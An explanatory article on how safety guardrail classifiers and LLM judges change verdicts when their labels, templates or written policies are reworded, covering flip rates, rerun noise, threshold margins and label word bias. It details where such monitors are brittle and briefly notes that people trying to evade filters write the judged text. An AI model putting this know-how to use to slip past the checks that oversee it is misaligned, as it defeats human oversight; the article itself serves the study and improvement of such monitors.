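# How guardrail classifiers respond to rewording of their rules and labels

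## Classifiers that read their labels and rules as text

A guardrail classifier is a program that reads a message entering or leaving an AI system and decides whether it breaks a set of rules. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, compares current models and describes how they are usually deployed. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model does, and an output guard reads the main model's answer before the user sees it. Some products run only one of these guards, and a single guardrail model can score both the prompt and the answer in one call.

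Older filters never received their rules as text. Many newer ones do each time they run, whether as a label such as "harassment", a list of forbidden categories or a long written policy. An operator can then change the filter by editing the text, but the filter's decisions now depend on wording that someone else might have written differently. A sound filter should return the same decision when a rule is reworded without changing its meaning, and a different decision when the meaning changes in a way that affects the case. Researchers have been slow to check this for written safety policies. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) report that earlier studies of language models acting as judges had not isolated the policy as the variable.

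### Fixed categories and named categories

Engineers build a conventional text classifier by collecting thousands of examples, having people sort them into categories, and training a model until its outputs match the sorting. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) points out that such a classifier turns its labels into index numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). It learns which texts go with number 3 without processing the word "sports", so renaming that category would not change its outputs.

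Older safety filters work the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier is not given the policy its human labellers followed. It has to infer that policy from what the "unsafe" examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, so a new policy requires retraining. These filters are still useful because they are fast and cheap to run, and they can be very accurate where examples are plentiful.

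A zero-shot classifier sorts text into categories that its user names only when using it, with no training examples for them. Yin and colleagues wanted this because there is no natural limit to the labels that might apply to a text. A report from an earthquake zone could count as news, as an expression of fear, or as evidence that people need shelter, and nobody can collect training data for every possible label in advance. The model has to rely on what the label means, so it must be given the label in words.

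### How classification by entailment works

One way to build a classifier that reads its labels as text is to use natural language inference (NLI). In this task, the model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing guitar on a stage" entails "Someone is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty", and is neutral towards "The man is famous". Large public collections of such pairs exist, so a model can learn the task without seeing any topic labels.

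Yin and colleagues observed that people classify a text by putting a candidate label into a sentence, such as "the text is about sports", and asking whether the sentence is true of what they have read. The classifier works the same way, with the text as the premise and the completed sentence as the hypothesis. The sentence comes from a template with a gap for the label. The template was "this text is about ?" for topics, "this text expresses ?" for emotions, and "the people there need ?" for emergencies. Yin and colleagues filled the gap with either the label itself or its dictionary definition.

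The model then makes one pass for each label. It reads the premise together with one hypothesis and returns a raw number for each of the three possible relations. Each added label requires another pass, so the documentation in MindNLP's *zero_shot_classification* describes the method as usually slower than a classifier with built-in classes but much more flexible.

The model card of Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, an NLI model trained on MultiNLI, gives an example with the text "one day I will see the world" and the labels travel, cooking and dancing. The card's template turns the labels into three hypotheses, "This example is travel", "This example is cooking" and "This example is dancing". The model makes one pass per hypothesis, and there are two ways to turn the raw numbers into scores.

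The first way compares the labels with each other. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the entailment numbers for the three hypotheses. The score of the first label is

exp(E₁) / (exp(E₁) + exp(E₂) + exp(E₃)),

and the other two follow the same pattern, so the scores always add up to 1. Travel gets 0.994, and dancing and cooking get about 0.003 each. In this mode some label has to come out on top, even for a text that fits none of them.

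The second way scores each label alone. It discards the neutral number and weighs entailment (E) against contradiction (C) for that one hypothesis:

exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(C)).

The card adds a fourth label, exploration, and scores each label independently. Travel scores 0.995, exploration 0.938, dancing 0.006 and cooking 0.002. The scores add up to nearly 2 because each label is judged as a separate question. With a cut-off at 0.5, the text receives two labels. Independent scoring usually suits a safety filter better, since a message can break several rules at once or none. Some software uses it automatically for a filter with one rule. The code in RubyDoc.info's *Informers::ZeroShotClassificationPipeline* switches to independent scoring when there is only one label, because a label compared with no others would always score 1.

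The choice of mode also determines whether rewording one label affects the scores of the others. When labels compete, their scores share a denominator, so renaming "cooking" also changes the score of "travel". The other scores don't change when each label is scored independently, and a contributor to the Hugging Face forum thread *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification* notes that submitting the labels one at a time should then give the same result as submitting them together.

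The method doesn't specify which template to use. Facebook's model card explains the technique with the hypothesis "This text is about politics", but its sample code uses "This example is {label}". The R Documentation page for *textZeroShot* lists this second template as the default, which turns the label "sports" into "This example is sports", and suggests that users try other templates for their own task.

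### Guard models and written policies

An NLI classifier tests one short sentence at a time, while a guard model can read a whole list of rules at once. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a set of rules.

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built an early model of this kind. They started from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and used 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house testers, keeping a quarter of them for evaluation. The model's input has four parts, in order: an instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's for unsafe content, a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what is and is not acceptable under each, the conversation, and a description of the output format. The model should write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line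 and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second. Each of those two words is a single token, the unit in which a language model produces text, so an operator who wants a score instead of a yes or no can use the probability of the first token.

In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's question is safe, but the assistant's reply is unsafe under O3, criminal planning. The same model handles both tasks, and the wording of the instruction determines whether it assesses the user's message or the assistant's reply. A guard model therefore has to react to some differences in wording and disregard others.

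A model that always saw the same six categories in training might learn to ignore the list, so Inan and colleagues varied it. In some training examples, they deleted a random selection of the categories that the example did not violate and kept the correct answer. In others, they deleted every category that the example did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe", so the same conversation could be unsafe under one list and safe under another. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise the format. None of these steps rewords a category's description while keeping its meaning.

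Later models let the operator, the company or person who runs the product, write the policy. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes in October 2025. It takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The policy can cover more than the usual harms. OpenAI's examples include a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out fake reviews. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with its partner ROOST, places the policy in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the content to judge in the user message. It recommends a policy with sections for instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The verdict can be a bare 0 or 1, or a structured record that also names the broken rule and gives a short rationale.

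A policy can be much shorter than that. The documentation of an AI service at UC San Diego has a sample policy for gpt-oss-safeguard whose only substantive rule is "A request violates this policy if it asks for credentials or secret keys." The rest specifies the output, which is either violation 0 with no category or violation 1 with the category "secrets". The sample message is "Send me the production API key." An API key is a secret code that lets one program use another, so the rule calls for violation 1, "secrets".

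The distinction between models with built-in rules and models that take any rules is less clear than vendors' descriptions suggest. OpenAI's guide groups Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma as "prebaked" models with fixed lists of categories. Yet Inan and colleagues report success with putting new policies in Llama Guard's prompt without further training, and Artificial Analysis gave ShieldGemma a custom guideline and classed it with gpt-oss-safeguard among the models that take a policy at run time. All these models accept rules in their input, but they may differ a good deal in how much those rules determine the verdict, and only testing can show how much.

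General-purpose language models can do the same job without special training. Artificial Analysis tried two of them with a short classifier instruction. Weng and colleagues study such models as judges of software agents. The judge reads a written policy and the agent's trajectory (the record of its inputs and actions), then returns "safe" or "unsafe". "Judge" here means any language model, specialised or not, that gives a verdict under written rules.

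### Who writes the rules and who writes the text

The developer of an NLI filter picks the labels but often uses the software library's default template. If a guard model has a standard category list, the vendor wrote it. Operators write the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI's guide names "policy crafters" and trust-and-safety engineers among its intended readers. OpenAI also publishes policies on risks to teenagers, prepared with input from outside organisations such as Common Sense Media, that developers can use unchanged. In a benchmark, the researchers write the policy.

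The text a guardrail classifier judges comes from a different source than its rules. The text comes from the user at the input guard, from the main model at the output guard, and from the agent and its surroundings in the evaluation of agents. The person with a motive to get past the filter normally writes the text but not the rules. The classifier still receives both as language in one input, which is presumably why the policy Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard warns against ever following instructions inside the user's message.

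### Two requirements on a verdict

The verdict is a function f(x, r) of the judged text x and the rule r. In an NLI filter, r is the template with its label, and in a guard model, r is the policy. A conventional classifier does not take a rule as input.

The first requirement is that rewording a rule without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. If r′ requires exactly what r requires, then f(x, r′) should equal f(x, r) for every text x. The second is that if x violates only one of two rules, r and r*, the classifier should flag x under that rule and not under the other. Weng and colleagues test this second requirement with a strict and a lenient version of one policy. When the lenient version replaces the strict one, a judge that follows the policy should move some cases from unsafe to safe and hardly any from safe to unsafe.

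The San Diego rule illustrates both requirements. The rewording "Asking for secret keys or credentials is a violation of this policy" has the same meaning, so the request for the API key should remain a violation. If the operator narrows the rule to requests for passwords, the verdict on that message should change from 1 to 0, because an API key is not a password. A message that asks for the administrator's password should be a violation under all three versions. An unchanged verdict is therefore often correct even when the rule's meaning changes, so a test of the second requirement needs texts whose status depends on the change.

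Weng and colleagues count two rules as equivalent only if three people compare them and all agree that six things are unchanged: how binding the rule is, what it covers, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, what happens by default, and how much risk it allows. For example, one of their sample clauses forbids an agent to share private information without verified authorization. Reordering the sentence to begin with "private information" keeps its meaning, but replacing "must not" with "should avoid" weakens it.

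Meeting one requirement means little unless the judge also meets the other. Suppose a judge's verdict depends only on the text, so that f(x, r) = g(x) for some function g. Then f(x, r′) = f(x, r) = g(x), and the judge meets the first requirement perfectly because rewording never changes its verdict. But f(x, r*) is also g(x), so the judge fails the second requirement on every text where the right answer has changed. This could easily happen in practice. A guard model that learned one definition of "unsafe" in training, and applied it whatever the operator wrote, would do very well in an experiment that only reworded rules. For this reason, Weng and colleagues treat the two tests as controls on each other. A judge whose verdict shifts at any edit would also shift a lot when a rule really changes, so the direction of the shifts has to count as well as the amount.

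### Flips, rerun noise and the excess flip rate

A flip is a different verdict on the same text after a change to the label, template or rule. The flip rate is the share of texts whose verdict flips when a reworded rule replaces the original. On its own, it overstates sensitivity to wording, because a language model may give different verdicts on the same input. Weng and colleagues ran each judge three times on identical prompts at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of the pairs of runs still disagreed, depending on the judge. This share is the rerun noise, which Weng and colleagues call jitter.

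The excess flip rate is the flip rate minus the rerun noise. Suppose a judge reads 200 texts under the original rule and again under an equivalent rewording, and 18 verdicts flip, so the flip rate is 9%. On a rerun with the original rule, 8 verdicts change, so the rerun noise is 4%. The excess is 5 percentage points, or a net 10 texts. The subtraction doesn't identify those 10 texts, since any one of the 18 might also have changed on a rerun.

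The measure mostly detects rewordings that weaken or reverse a fairly firm verdict, and a value slightly below zero need not be an error. Suppose the judge labels a given text "unsafe" with probability p under the old wording and q under the new, and that each run is an independent draw. Two runs under the old wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while one run under the old wording and one under the new disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The expected excess is the second probability minus the first, which equals (q − p)(1 − 2p). If a rewording moves the probability of "unsafe" from 0.1 to 0.6, the expected excess for that text is 0.4. If p = 0.5, it is zero whatever the value of q. If the rewording makes the judge more certain of the verdict it already favoured, for instance by moving the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected excess is slightly negative.

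An experiment also needs enough texts to distinguish a real excess from chance. In the example of 200 texts, the standard error of the 5-point excess is about 2.5 points if no text changed in both comparisons, so the result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard. Weng and colleagues calculate that with rerun noise of 5%, an experiment needs about 185 texts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point excess, and 477 for a 3-point excess.

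## Why a change of wording can change a verdict

A positive excess flip rate shows that a rewording changed some verdicts, but not why those verdicts changed and others didn't. The explanations in the literature concern how close a score is to the cut-off, how labels compete for probability, and a model's bias toward certain words. Safety training may also give a model a notion of harm that keeps its verdicts fixed even when the rule changes. Sometimes the two wordings differ in meaning, so the flip is correct.

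### Distance from the threshold

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The margin is the score minus the threshold. Suppose a filter flags every text that scores above 0, and four texts score 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.5. If rewording the rule lowers every score by 0.4, the new scores are −0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 2.1. The filter no longer flags the first two texts, because their margins were smaller than 0.4. It still flags the other two, even though their scores fell by the same amount.

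In general, a fall of d flips exactly the texts with margins above 0 and at most d. If F(t) is the share of texts with a margin of t or less, the flip rate is F(d) − F(0), which for a small d is roughly d times the density of texts at the threshold. The flip rate therefore depends on the texts as well as the judge. If the four scores had been 0.9, 1.4, 2.5 and 3.0, the same rewording would have flipped nothing. A benchmark full of borderline cases will produce more flips than one full of blatant cases, so flip rates from different datasets are not directly comparable.

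In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models that read both images and text yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage of text. They defined the margin as m = log P(yes) − log P(no), so a model answers "yes" when m is above 0, and found that adding the text changed the margin to something close to am + b. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. The model therefore needed an original margin above about 1.9 (1.05/0.55) to keep answering "yes". The flips come from b, because multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign.

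On a second benchmark, MME, the fitted values were nearly the same (0.54 and −1.08), but 9.0% of answers flipped, compared with 2.3% on POPE. This is probably because more of the MME questions had margins in the vulnerable range. Wang and colleagues also found that flips were most common at small margins across models and benchmarks. They added irrelevant text and did not reword a rule, so their experiment supports the mechanism but gives no estimate for guardrails.

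Rerun noise is also concentrated near the threshold. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. When she reran the judge on identical inputs, the outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts where a separate run had scored the two answers as tied, but on about 5% of those with the widest margins. She then gave the judge new criteria that put accuracy first, which changed the meaning of the instructions as well as their wording. The average margin was 0.69 out of a maximum of 2 among prompts whose outcome changed, and 1.05 among the rest.

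The margin account could be wrong, but it can be tested. If a rewording shifts all scores by about the same amount, flips should become rarer as margins widen, and any flips beyond rerun noise should go in the same direction. Frequent flips at wide margins, or more flips in both directions than rerun noise explains, would mean that the shift varies considerably from text to text. Allowing a different shift for each text would make the account fit those results, but it would then no longer predict anything.

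The nearest thing to a test on written safety policies is mildly unfavourable. Weng and colleagues used agent records that carry two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. They called a record clear if the labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed. One would expect ambiguous records to lie closer to a judge's threshold and to flip more. The excess flip rates under equivalent rewordings were in fact similar:

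| Judge | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |

The comparison by Weng and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that sensitivity to wording depends on the judge and not on the item. Two of the judges saw only 50 ambiguous records each, and subtracting rerun noise hides some of the effect on the least certain texts, where the expected excess over that noise is close to zero. Human disagreement is also a poor substitute for a judge's own margin, since a model can be confident where people disagree. A better test would record the judge's probability of "unsafe" under the original policy and check whether the texts near 50% are the ones that flip.

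*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) seeks to explain why rewording moves a score by examining the vectors that a language model converts a prompt into and transforms layer by layer. Let Δh be the difference between the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and g the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability of a given next token responds to changes in the vector. To a first approximation, the change in that log-probability can be no larger than ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖. This limit would approach zero if the vectors for prompts with the same meaning converged, but in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, ‖Δh‖ grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers.

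A high limit allows a large change in the score but doesn't show that one occurs. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Changing the order of the words in a template moved the vectors further than replacing a word with a synonym. If that carries over to policies and to larger judges, moving a clause should shift scores more than swapping one verb for another.

### Labels that compete

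Liu and Chu also report that, in most of their models, the template explained more of the variation in raw scores than the question did. But a template can raise the scores of all the answers together without changing which is highest, so this result doesn't mean that the template decided the answers. When the label with the highest score becomes the verdict, only the differences between the labels' scores affect the outcome.

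Suppose an NLI classifier gives two labels entailment scores of 2.0 and 1.6. In the competing mode of Facebook's example, the softmax function turns these scores into shares, and the first label gets exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.6)), or 60%. If rewording the labels changes the scores to 1.5 and 1.9, the first label's share falls to 40% and the classifier picks the second. If both scores had fallen by 0.5, the shares would have stayed the same. The margin account therefore covers competition between two labels, with the difference between their scores as the margin. Here the rewording changed the margin from 0.4 to −0.4.

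With more labels, a verdict can change in more ways. Suppose the operator adds a third label, which scores 1.8, to the original pair. The shares become 40%, 27% and 33%. An NLI model scores each hypothesis in a separate pass, so the first two scores don't change and the first label still leads. But a filter that blocks a message only when a label's share exceeds 50% would now let the message through. If the operator then renames the third label and its score rises to 2.1, that label takes the lead with 40%, even though the first label's wording and raw score haven't changed.

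A generative model usually reads all the labels in one prompt, so renaming or moving one can change the raw scores of the others. *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-shot Classification* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2024) found that label order usually made little difference. But on one dataset with two labels, swapping the order of a pair that worked well could lower macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that weights all classes equally, by more than 0.2. A softmax over fixed scores could not cause this drop, because it would give each label the same probability in any order.

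Labels can also lose probability to words that aren't on the list. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that a language model spreads probability over every possible string, including different ways of writing the same answer. Suppose a model gives 20% to "harassment", 15% to "bullying", 15% to "abuse" and 30% to "harmless". If the only permitted labels are "harassment" and "harmless", then "harmless" wins, although half the probability went to words for mistreatment. Renaming a label can therefore change the verdict just because the new name has fewer common synonyms.

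Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how much more probable a label became once the model had read the text. Later, Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *GEN-Z*, reversed the calculation and measured how probable the text was given a description of each label. The text is the same string in every comparison, so a label no longer loses probability to its own synonyms. The phrasing of the description still affected the results, so they pooled results over about ten paraphrases to reduce its effect.

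### Words that a model favours

A model may be biased toward one label word regardless of the text it reads. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Flan-T5 tended to label every post in one social media dataset "support" when the choices were "support", "deny" and "neither". Llama 3.1 answered "supportive" too often when the alternative was "opposed", and this was its worst label pair on seven of nine datasets.

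Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, proposed a way to estimate and remove such a preference without labelled examples. Let P(k | x) be the probability of class k for text x, after the probabilities of the permitted label words have been scaled to add up to 1. The correction gives each class a weight αₖ:

new P(k | x) = αₖ P(k | x) / Σᵢ αᵢ P(i | x).

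They estimated the weights in two ways. Prior matching runs the classifier on a collection of unlabelled texts and adjusts the weights until the average probability of each class equals its expected share, for example 50% each for good and bad reviews. The null-input method needs no texts. It gives the model the prompt with the text left blank and sets each weight αₖ to 1 divided by the probability of that class's label word. Suppose the blank prompt gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.2, while a review gives them 0.45 and 0.30. The uncorrected classifier chooses "good". Dividing the review's probabilities by the blank prompt's gives 0.75 for "good" and 1.5 for "bad", so the corrected classifier chooses "bad" with a probability of 67%.

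With two classes, the correction adds the same number, log(α₁/α₂), to the log-odds of every text, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. Word bias of this kind is therefore an example of the uniform shift in the margin account. The correction also provides a test of that account. If renaming a label only shifts every score by a constant, the right weights should remove nearly all of the renaming's effect.

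Liusie and colleagues ran a version of Flan-T5 with six prompts and 25 pairs of label words. On Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of film reviews, accuracy averaged 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points across wordings. The null-input method raised accuracy to 89.1% and cut the deviation to 3.8 points, and prior matching reached 90.9% and 1.6 points. On SNLI, a dataset of premise and hypothesis pairs, prior matching raised accuracy from 45.2% to 78.5%, but the deviation was still 9.3 points. It was 8.2 points even with weights chosen using the correct answers, so on that task the wording evidently did more than shift all the scores by a constant.

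These results come from an earlier generation of models, and prior matching doesn't transfer easily to safety filters because it requires knowing how common each class is. If 2% of messages break a rule and the operator assumes an even split, the correction will push the average probability of "unsafe" up to 50%. The simple null-input formula has the same weakness, since its derivation assumes equally common classes. Both methods also need the probabilities of the label words. An operator can read these from Llama Guard's first token, but they mean less when a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

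A model can respond too strongly to words in a rule as well as in a label. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that language models treat words such as "must" as a strong sign of an obligation whatever the context. When weaker expressions such as "recommend" replaced them, the models found far fewer obligations, even in situations that clearly involved a duty. This suggests that a judge applying a written policy may give too much weight to a rule's verb and too little to the rest of the rule.

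### When two wordings are equivalent

In all these accounts, a flip counts as an error, which is fair only if the two wordings require the same thing. Weng and colleagues' sample clause reads "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." Changing only "must not share" to "is prohibited from sharing" keeps the rule's force and scope, and it is hard to think of a case that one version would forbid and the other allow.

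Weng and colleagues' example of this kind of rewording changes more than the verb: "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." Suppose an employer authorizes an agent to send an employee's file to an insurer, but the employee has not agreed. The employer's authorization might satisfy the original rule, but many readers would take "consent" to mean the employee's consent. Ordinary synonyms can therefore change the verdict in a case the person rewriting the rule didn't have in mind.

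"Should avoid" is weaker than "must not". In the corresponding example, the agent should avoid sharing private information "without reasonable indication of authorization", which also lowers the standard of proof. Suppose someone writes from a colleague's email address, and the agent gives them a client's phone number without checking who they are. This violates the original rule, which requires verification. Under the weaker rule, the familiar address may be enough indication, in which case a judge that switches to "safe" is following the policy.

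Moving an exception to the front is a harder case. The original clause only forbids unauthorized sharing and leaves authorized sharing to the other rules. The reworded clause first states that sharing is acceptable once the agent has verified authorization, and then that sharing without it is a violation. Suppose another rule forbids helping with fraud, and a user authorizes the agent to send out his own account details as part of a fraud. The sharing is acceptable under the reworded clause, but the fraud rule forbids it. Weng and colleagues answer that the order of a policy does not set priorities and that a judge should apply the whole policy. On that reading the two versions are equivalent, though Weng and colleagues accept that the move may make an obligation more prominent.

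Two phrasings may never mean exactly the same thing. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) argues that "should", "must" and "have to" differ in force, in the authority they invoke, and in the relationship they assume between speaker and listener. A similar doubt applies to *When Stability Fails* (2026), in which models selected genes from identical data under two very similar prompts. The results differed between the prompts even when each prompt gave stable results on reruns, but the paper acknowledges that the prompts differed slightly in emphasis. If every such difference can justify a different verdict, no experiment can show that a judge was wrong to change its verdict.

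Equivalence need only hold for the cases the judge has to decide. Two rules are equivalent on a set of cases if the correct verdict for every case in the set is the same under both. A difference in tone that never changes the correct verdict doesn't matter, which is why human certifiers look for specific changes in what a rule requires. But two rules that are equivalent on a benchmark without personnel files may require different verdicts when a company uses the filter in its human resources department.

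Borderline cases are still difficult because a small difference in emphasis is most likely to matter in them, and the margin account also predicts flips there. A flip on a borderline case could therefore come from an unreliable judge or from one that responded to a real nuance in the wording.

The records that Weng and colleagues call clear are better evidence, because people reached the same verdict on them under the strict and the lenient standard. If the labels are right and a rewording stays within the range of those two standards, the change in meaning can't justify a different verdict. The excess flips on clear records are therefore hard to explain as sensitivity to meaning. In one such record, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request, and the judge called this unsafe on every rerun. Moving the policy's exception to the front changed the verdict to "safe", which was better,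 although the exception had nothing to do with the case.

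## Experiments on labels and templates in zero-shot classifiers

An NLI classifier's sensitivity to wording is easy to test by changing the label or the template and running the classifier again on the same texts. Several research groups have done this, and in some cases changing one or two words moved performance by more than ten points. But nearly all of them reported an overall score for each wording without counting how many texts were classified differently, and many of the wordings they compared differ in meaning.

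### From scores to flips

The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall. For a given category, precision (P) is the share of the texts the classifier puts in the category that belong there. Recall (R) is the share of the texts belonging there that the classifier finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. Suppose 10 of 100 messages break a rule, and a filter flags 12 messages, including 8 of those 10. Precision is 8/12, recall is 8/10, and F1 is 0.73. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category. F1 for the harmless messages is 0.97 here, so macro F1 is 0.85. Weighted F1 gives larger categories more weight. Many papers multiply these scores by 100.

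Two wordings can have the same F1 and still lead to different verdicts on many messages. Suppose that, after a rewording, the filter again flags 12 messages and catches 8 of the 10 it should catch, but the 2 it misses and the 4 false alarms are all different messages from before. Every score is unchanged, yet 12 of the 100 verdicts have flipped.

A difference in scores means that some verdicts flipped. With two categories, a verdict flips exactly when one wording gets the text right and the other gets it wrong. The flip rate is therefore at least the difference in accuracy (the share of correct verdicts) and at most the sum of the two error rates. For example, if the accuracies are 80% and 75%, the flip rate could be anywhere from 5% to 45%. Since an NLI classifier doesn't sample its answers, rerunning it with the same wording should change almost no verdicts, so nearly all of those flips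 would come from the change in wording.

### Label words and dictionary definitions

Yin and colleagues compared three ways of filling the gap in a template: the label word, its dictionary definition, or both. With both, a label applied if the model found that the text entailed either hypothesis. They used BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained it separately on three collections of entailment pairs, called RTE, FEVER and MNLI. The models then sorted questions from Yahoo by topic, short texts by emotion, and reports from crisis areas by situation. The scores are accuracy for topics and weighted F1 for the other two tasks, in percent:

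| Task | Training data | Word | Definition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | RTE | 44.9 | 14.5 | 43.8 |
| Topic | FEVER | 42.0 | 25.3 | 40.1 |
| Topic | MNLI | 43.4 | 17.2 | 37.9 |
| Emotion | RTE | 12.4 | 3.4 | 12.6 |
| Emotion | FEVER | 26.7 | 18.7 | 24.7 |
| Emotion | MNLI | 21.2 | 16.8 | 22.3 |
| Situation | RTE | 37.7 | 14.1 | 37.2 |
| Situation | FEVER | 24.5 | 19.2 | 21.0 |
| Situation | MNLI | 14.7 | 11.8 | 15.4 |

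Replacing the label word with its definition lowered accuracy in all nine comparisons. On topics, the model trained on RTE scored 44.9% with the word and 14.5% with the definition. Always choosing the same topic would have scored 10%. Using the word and definition together was slightly better than the word alone in three cases and worse in six.

This result is only partly a failure of the first requirement, that equivalent rewordings should not change the verdict. A definition is supposed to mean the same as the word it defines, but a longer hypothesis gives the model more claims to check. The definition of "shelter" was "a structure that provides privacy and protection from danger". A report that a flood has destroyed people's homes supports the hypothesis that they need shelter, but it may not mention privacy, and a strict reader could fairly decline to infer that they need it.

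Yin and colleagues also looked at each situation separately. The classifier did well on "water", "shelter" and "food" and badly on "evacuation", "infrastructure" and "regime change". They suggest that the first three are common words that are easy to match to the text, though those categories also had more examples. If the classifier works by matching, its output depends on the particular word chosen for the label, not just on the label's meaning.

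### Inference or word matching

*Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2021) examined how much the entailment training contributed. Ma and colleagues kept the templates and definitions of Yin and colleagues and added three datasets, on news topics, film reviews and requests to a voice assistant. BERT learns to predict whether one passage follows another before it has any entailment training. Ma and colleagues used that prediction in place of entailment, with the same texts and hypotheses.

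The untrained version did surprisingly well, reaching 53.1% on the Yahoo topics when it read the hypothesis before the text, compared with 49.1% for the best entailment model. It also led on film reviews (79.7% against 71.7%) and voice-assistant requests (81.3% against 77.6%). The entailment models did better on emotions and situations, where all the scores were poor. So on several tasks the model could classify about as well by judging whether two passages belong together, which need not involve working out what follows from the text.

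Ma and colleagues also trained BERT on MNLI five times with different settings and random seeds. All five models scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on entailment. With identical wording, their scores ranged from 26.9% to 50.2% on the Yahoo topics and from 50.0% to 77.7% on news topics. These gaps are as large as most of the differences researchers attribute to templates. Testing many templates on one published copy of a model can therefore show which works best for that copy, but a different template might work best after another training run.

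Ma and colleagues also shuffled the words of each input at random. The MNLI model's accuracy rose by 1.6 points on Yahoo topics and by 2.7 points on news topics. Since shuffling removes most of a sentence's grammar, they concluded that these models may rely on shallow word patterns. But only 54.8% of the Yahoo predictions stayed the same. Accuracy there barely changed, presumably because many predictions switched from one wrong topic to another. Word order therefore affected the model's predictions, even if it didn't make them more accurate. The result also shows that accuracy can stay stable while many predictions flip.

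Three attempts to make the models rely less on matching words mostly failed. One added training sentences with altered grammar, another gave less weight to examples that a model could solve by word overlap, and the last trained the model alongside a second one that captured the overlap. All three raised scores on a test designed to catch this shortcut, from 53.0% to between 64.5% and 67.3%. None improved topic classification, where accuracy on Yahoo fell from 49.1% to between 43.4% and 48.5%. Accuracy on film reviews and situations improved somewhat, though accuracy on situations started very low. Using labelled examples of the target task to choose among training runs reduced the variation on Yahoo, but operators of zero-shot classifiers usually have no such examples.

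### Templates that suit one kind of text

In *Natural Language Inference Prompts for Zero-shot Emotion Classification in Text across Corpora*, Plaza-del-Arco, Martín-Valdivia and Klinger (2022) tested three NLI models with four ways of naming an emotion: the bare word ("joy"), "This text expresses joy", "This person feels joyful", and "This person expresses" followed by a dictionary definition. The texts were tweets, sentences from blogs, and people's accounts of emotional events in their lives.

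For all three models, the bare word worked best on the tweets, "This text expresses" on the accounts of events, and "This person feels" on the blogs. The definition again did worst. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think the bare word suited the tweets because their labels came from single-word hashtags such as #anger. If so, a template's score depends partly on how well it matches the dataset's labelling method, and an operator whose messages have no hashtags shouldn't expect the same benefit.

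In a further test, they replaced each emotion's name with six related words and averaged the results. This usually helped, except with bare words on the tweets and with "This person feels" on the blogs. Some of the related words are far from equivalent to the emotion's name, such as "achievement" for joy and "responsibility" for guilt.

The paper doesn't count flips, but its results give a minimum for how often the wordings disagreed. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues combined the wordings by averaging their probabilities. They also calculated the score of an imaginary oracle that picks the right emotion whenever at least one wording produces it. With every emotion counted equally, the oracle was right for 69% of the tweets, 80% of the blog sentences and 80% of the accounts of events, while the average was right for 44%, 65% and 62%. If every wording had produced the right emotion for a text,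 the average would have too. The wordings must therefore have disagreed on at least 25% of the tweets, 15% of the blog sentences and 18% of the accounts, again with every emotion counted equally.

These figures are high, but they count disagreement between any wordings in a set that includes definitions and loose synonyms, so they are little guide to the effect of a single careful rewording. Most of the published examples that were classified correctly under every wording name the feeling outright, with words like "angry", "nervous" or "ashamed". That fits the margin account, since clear cases should have wide margins. But one example is just "Snow in October!", which was classified as surprise under every wording.

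Translation is in some ways a cleaner test, since a translated template is meant to have exactly the same meaning. *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification than Target-Language Prompts* (Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes, 2024) compared English templates with templates in the language of the text. The English templates consistently performed better, even on texts in other languages. A platform that writes its labels in its users' language might therefore get worse results than one that leaves them in English.

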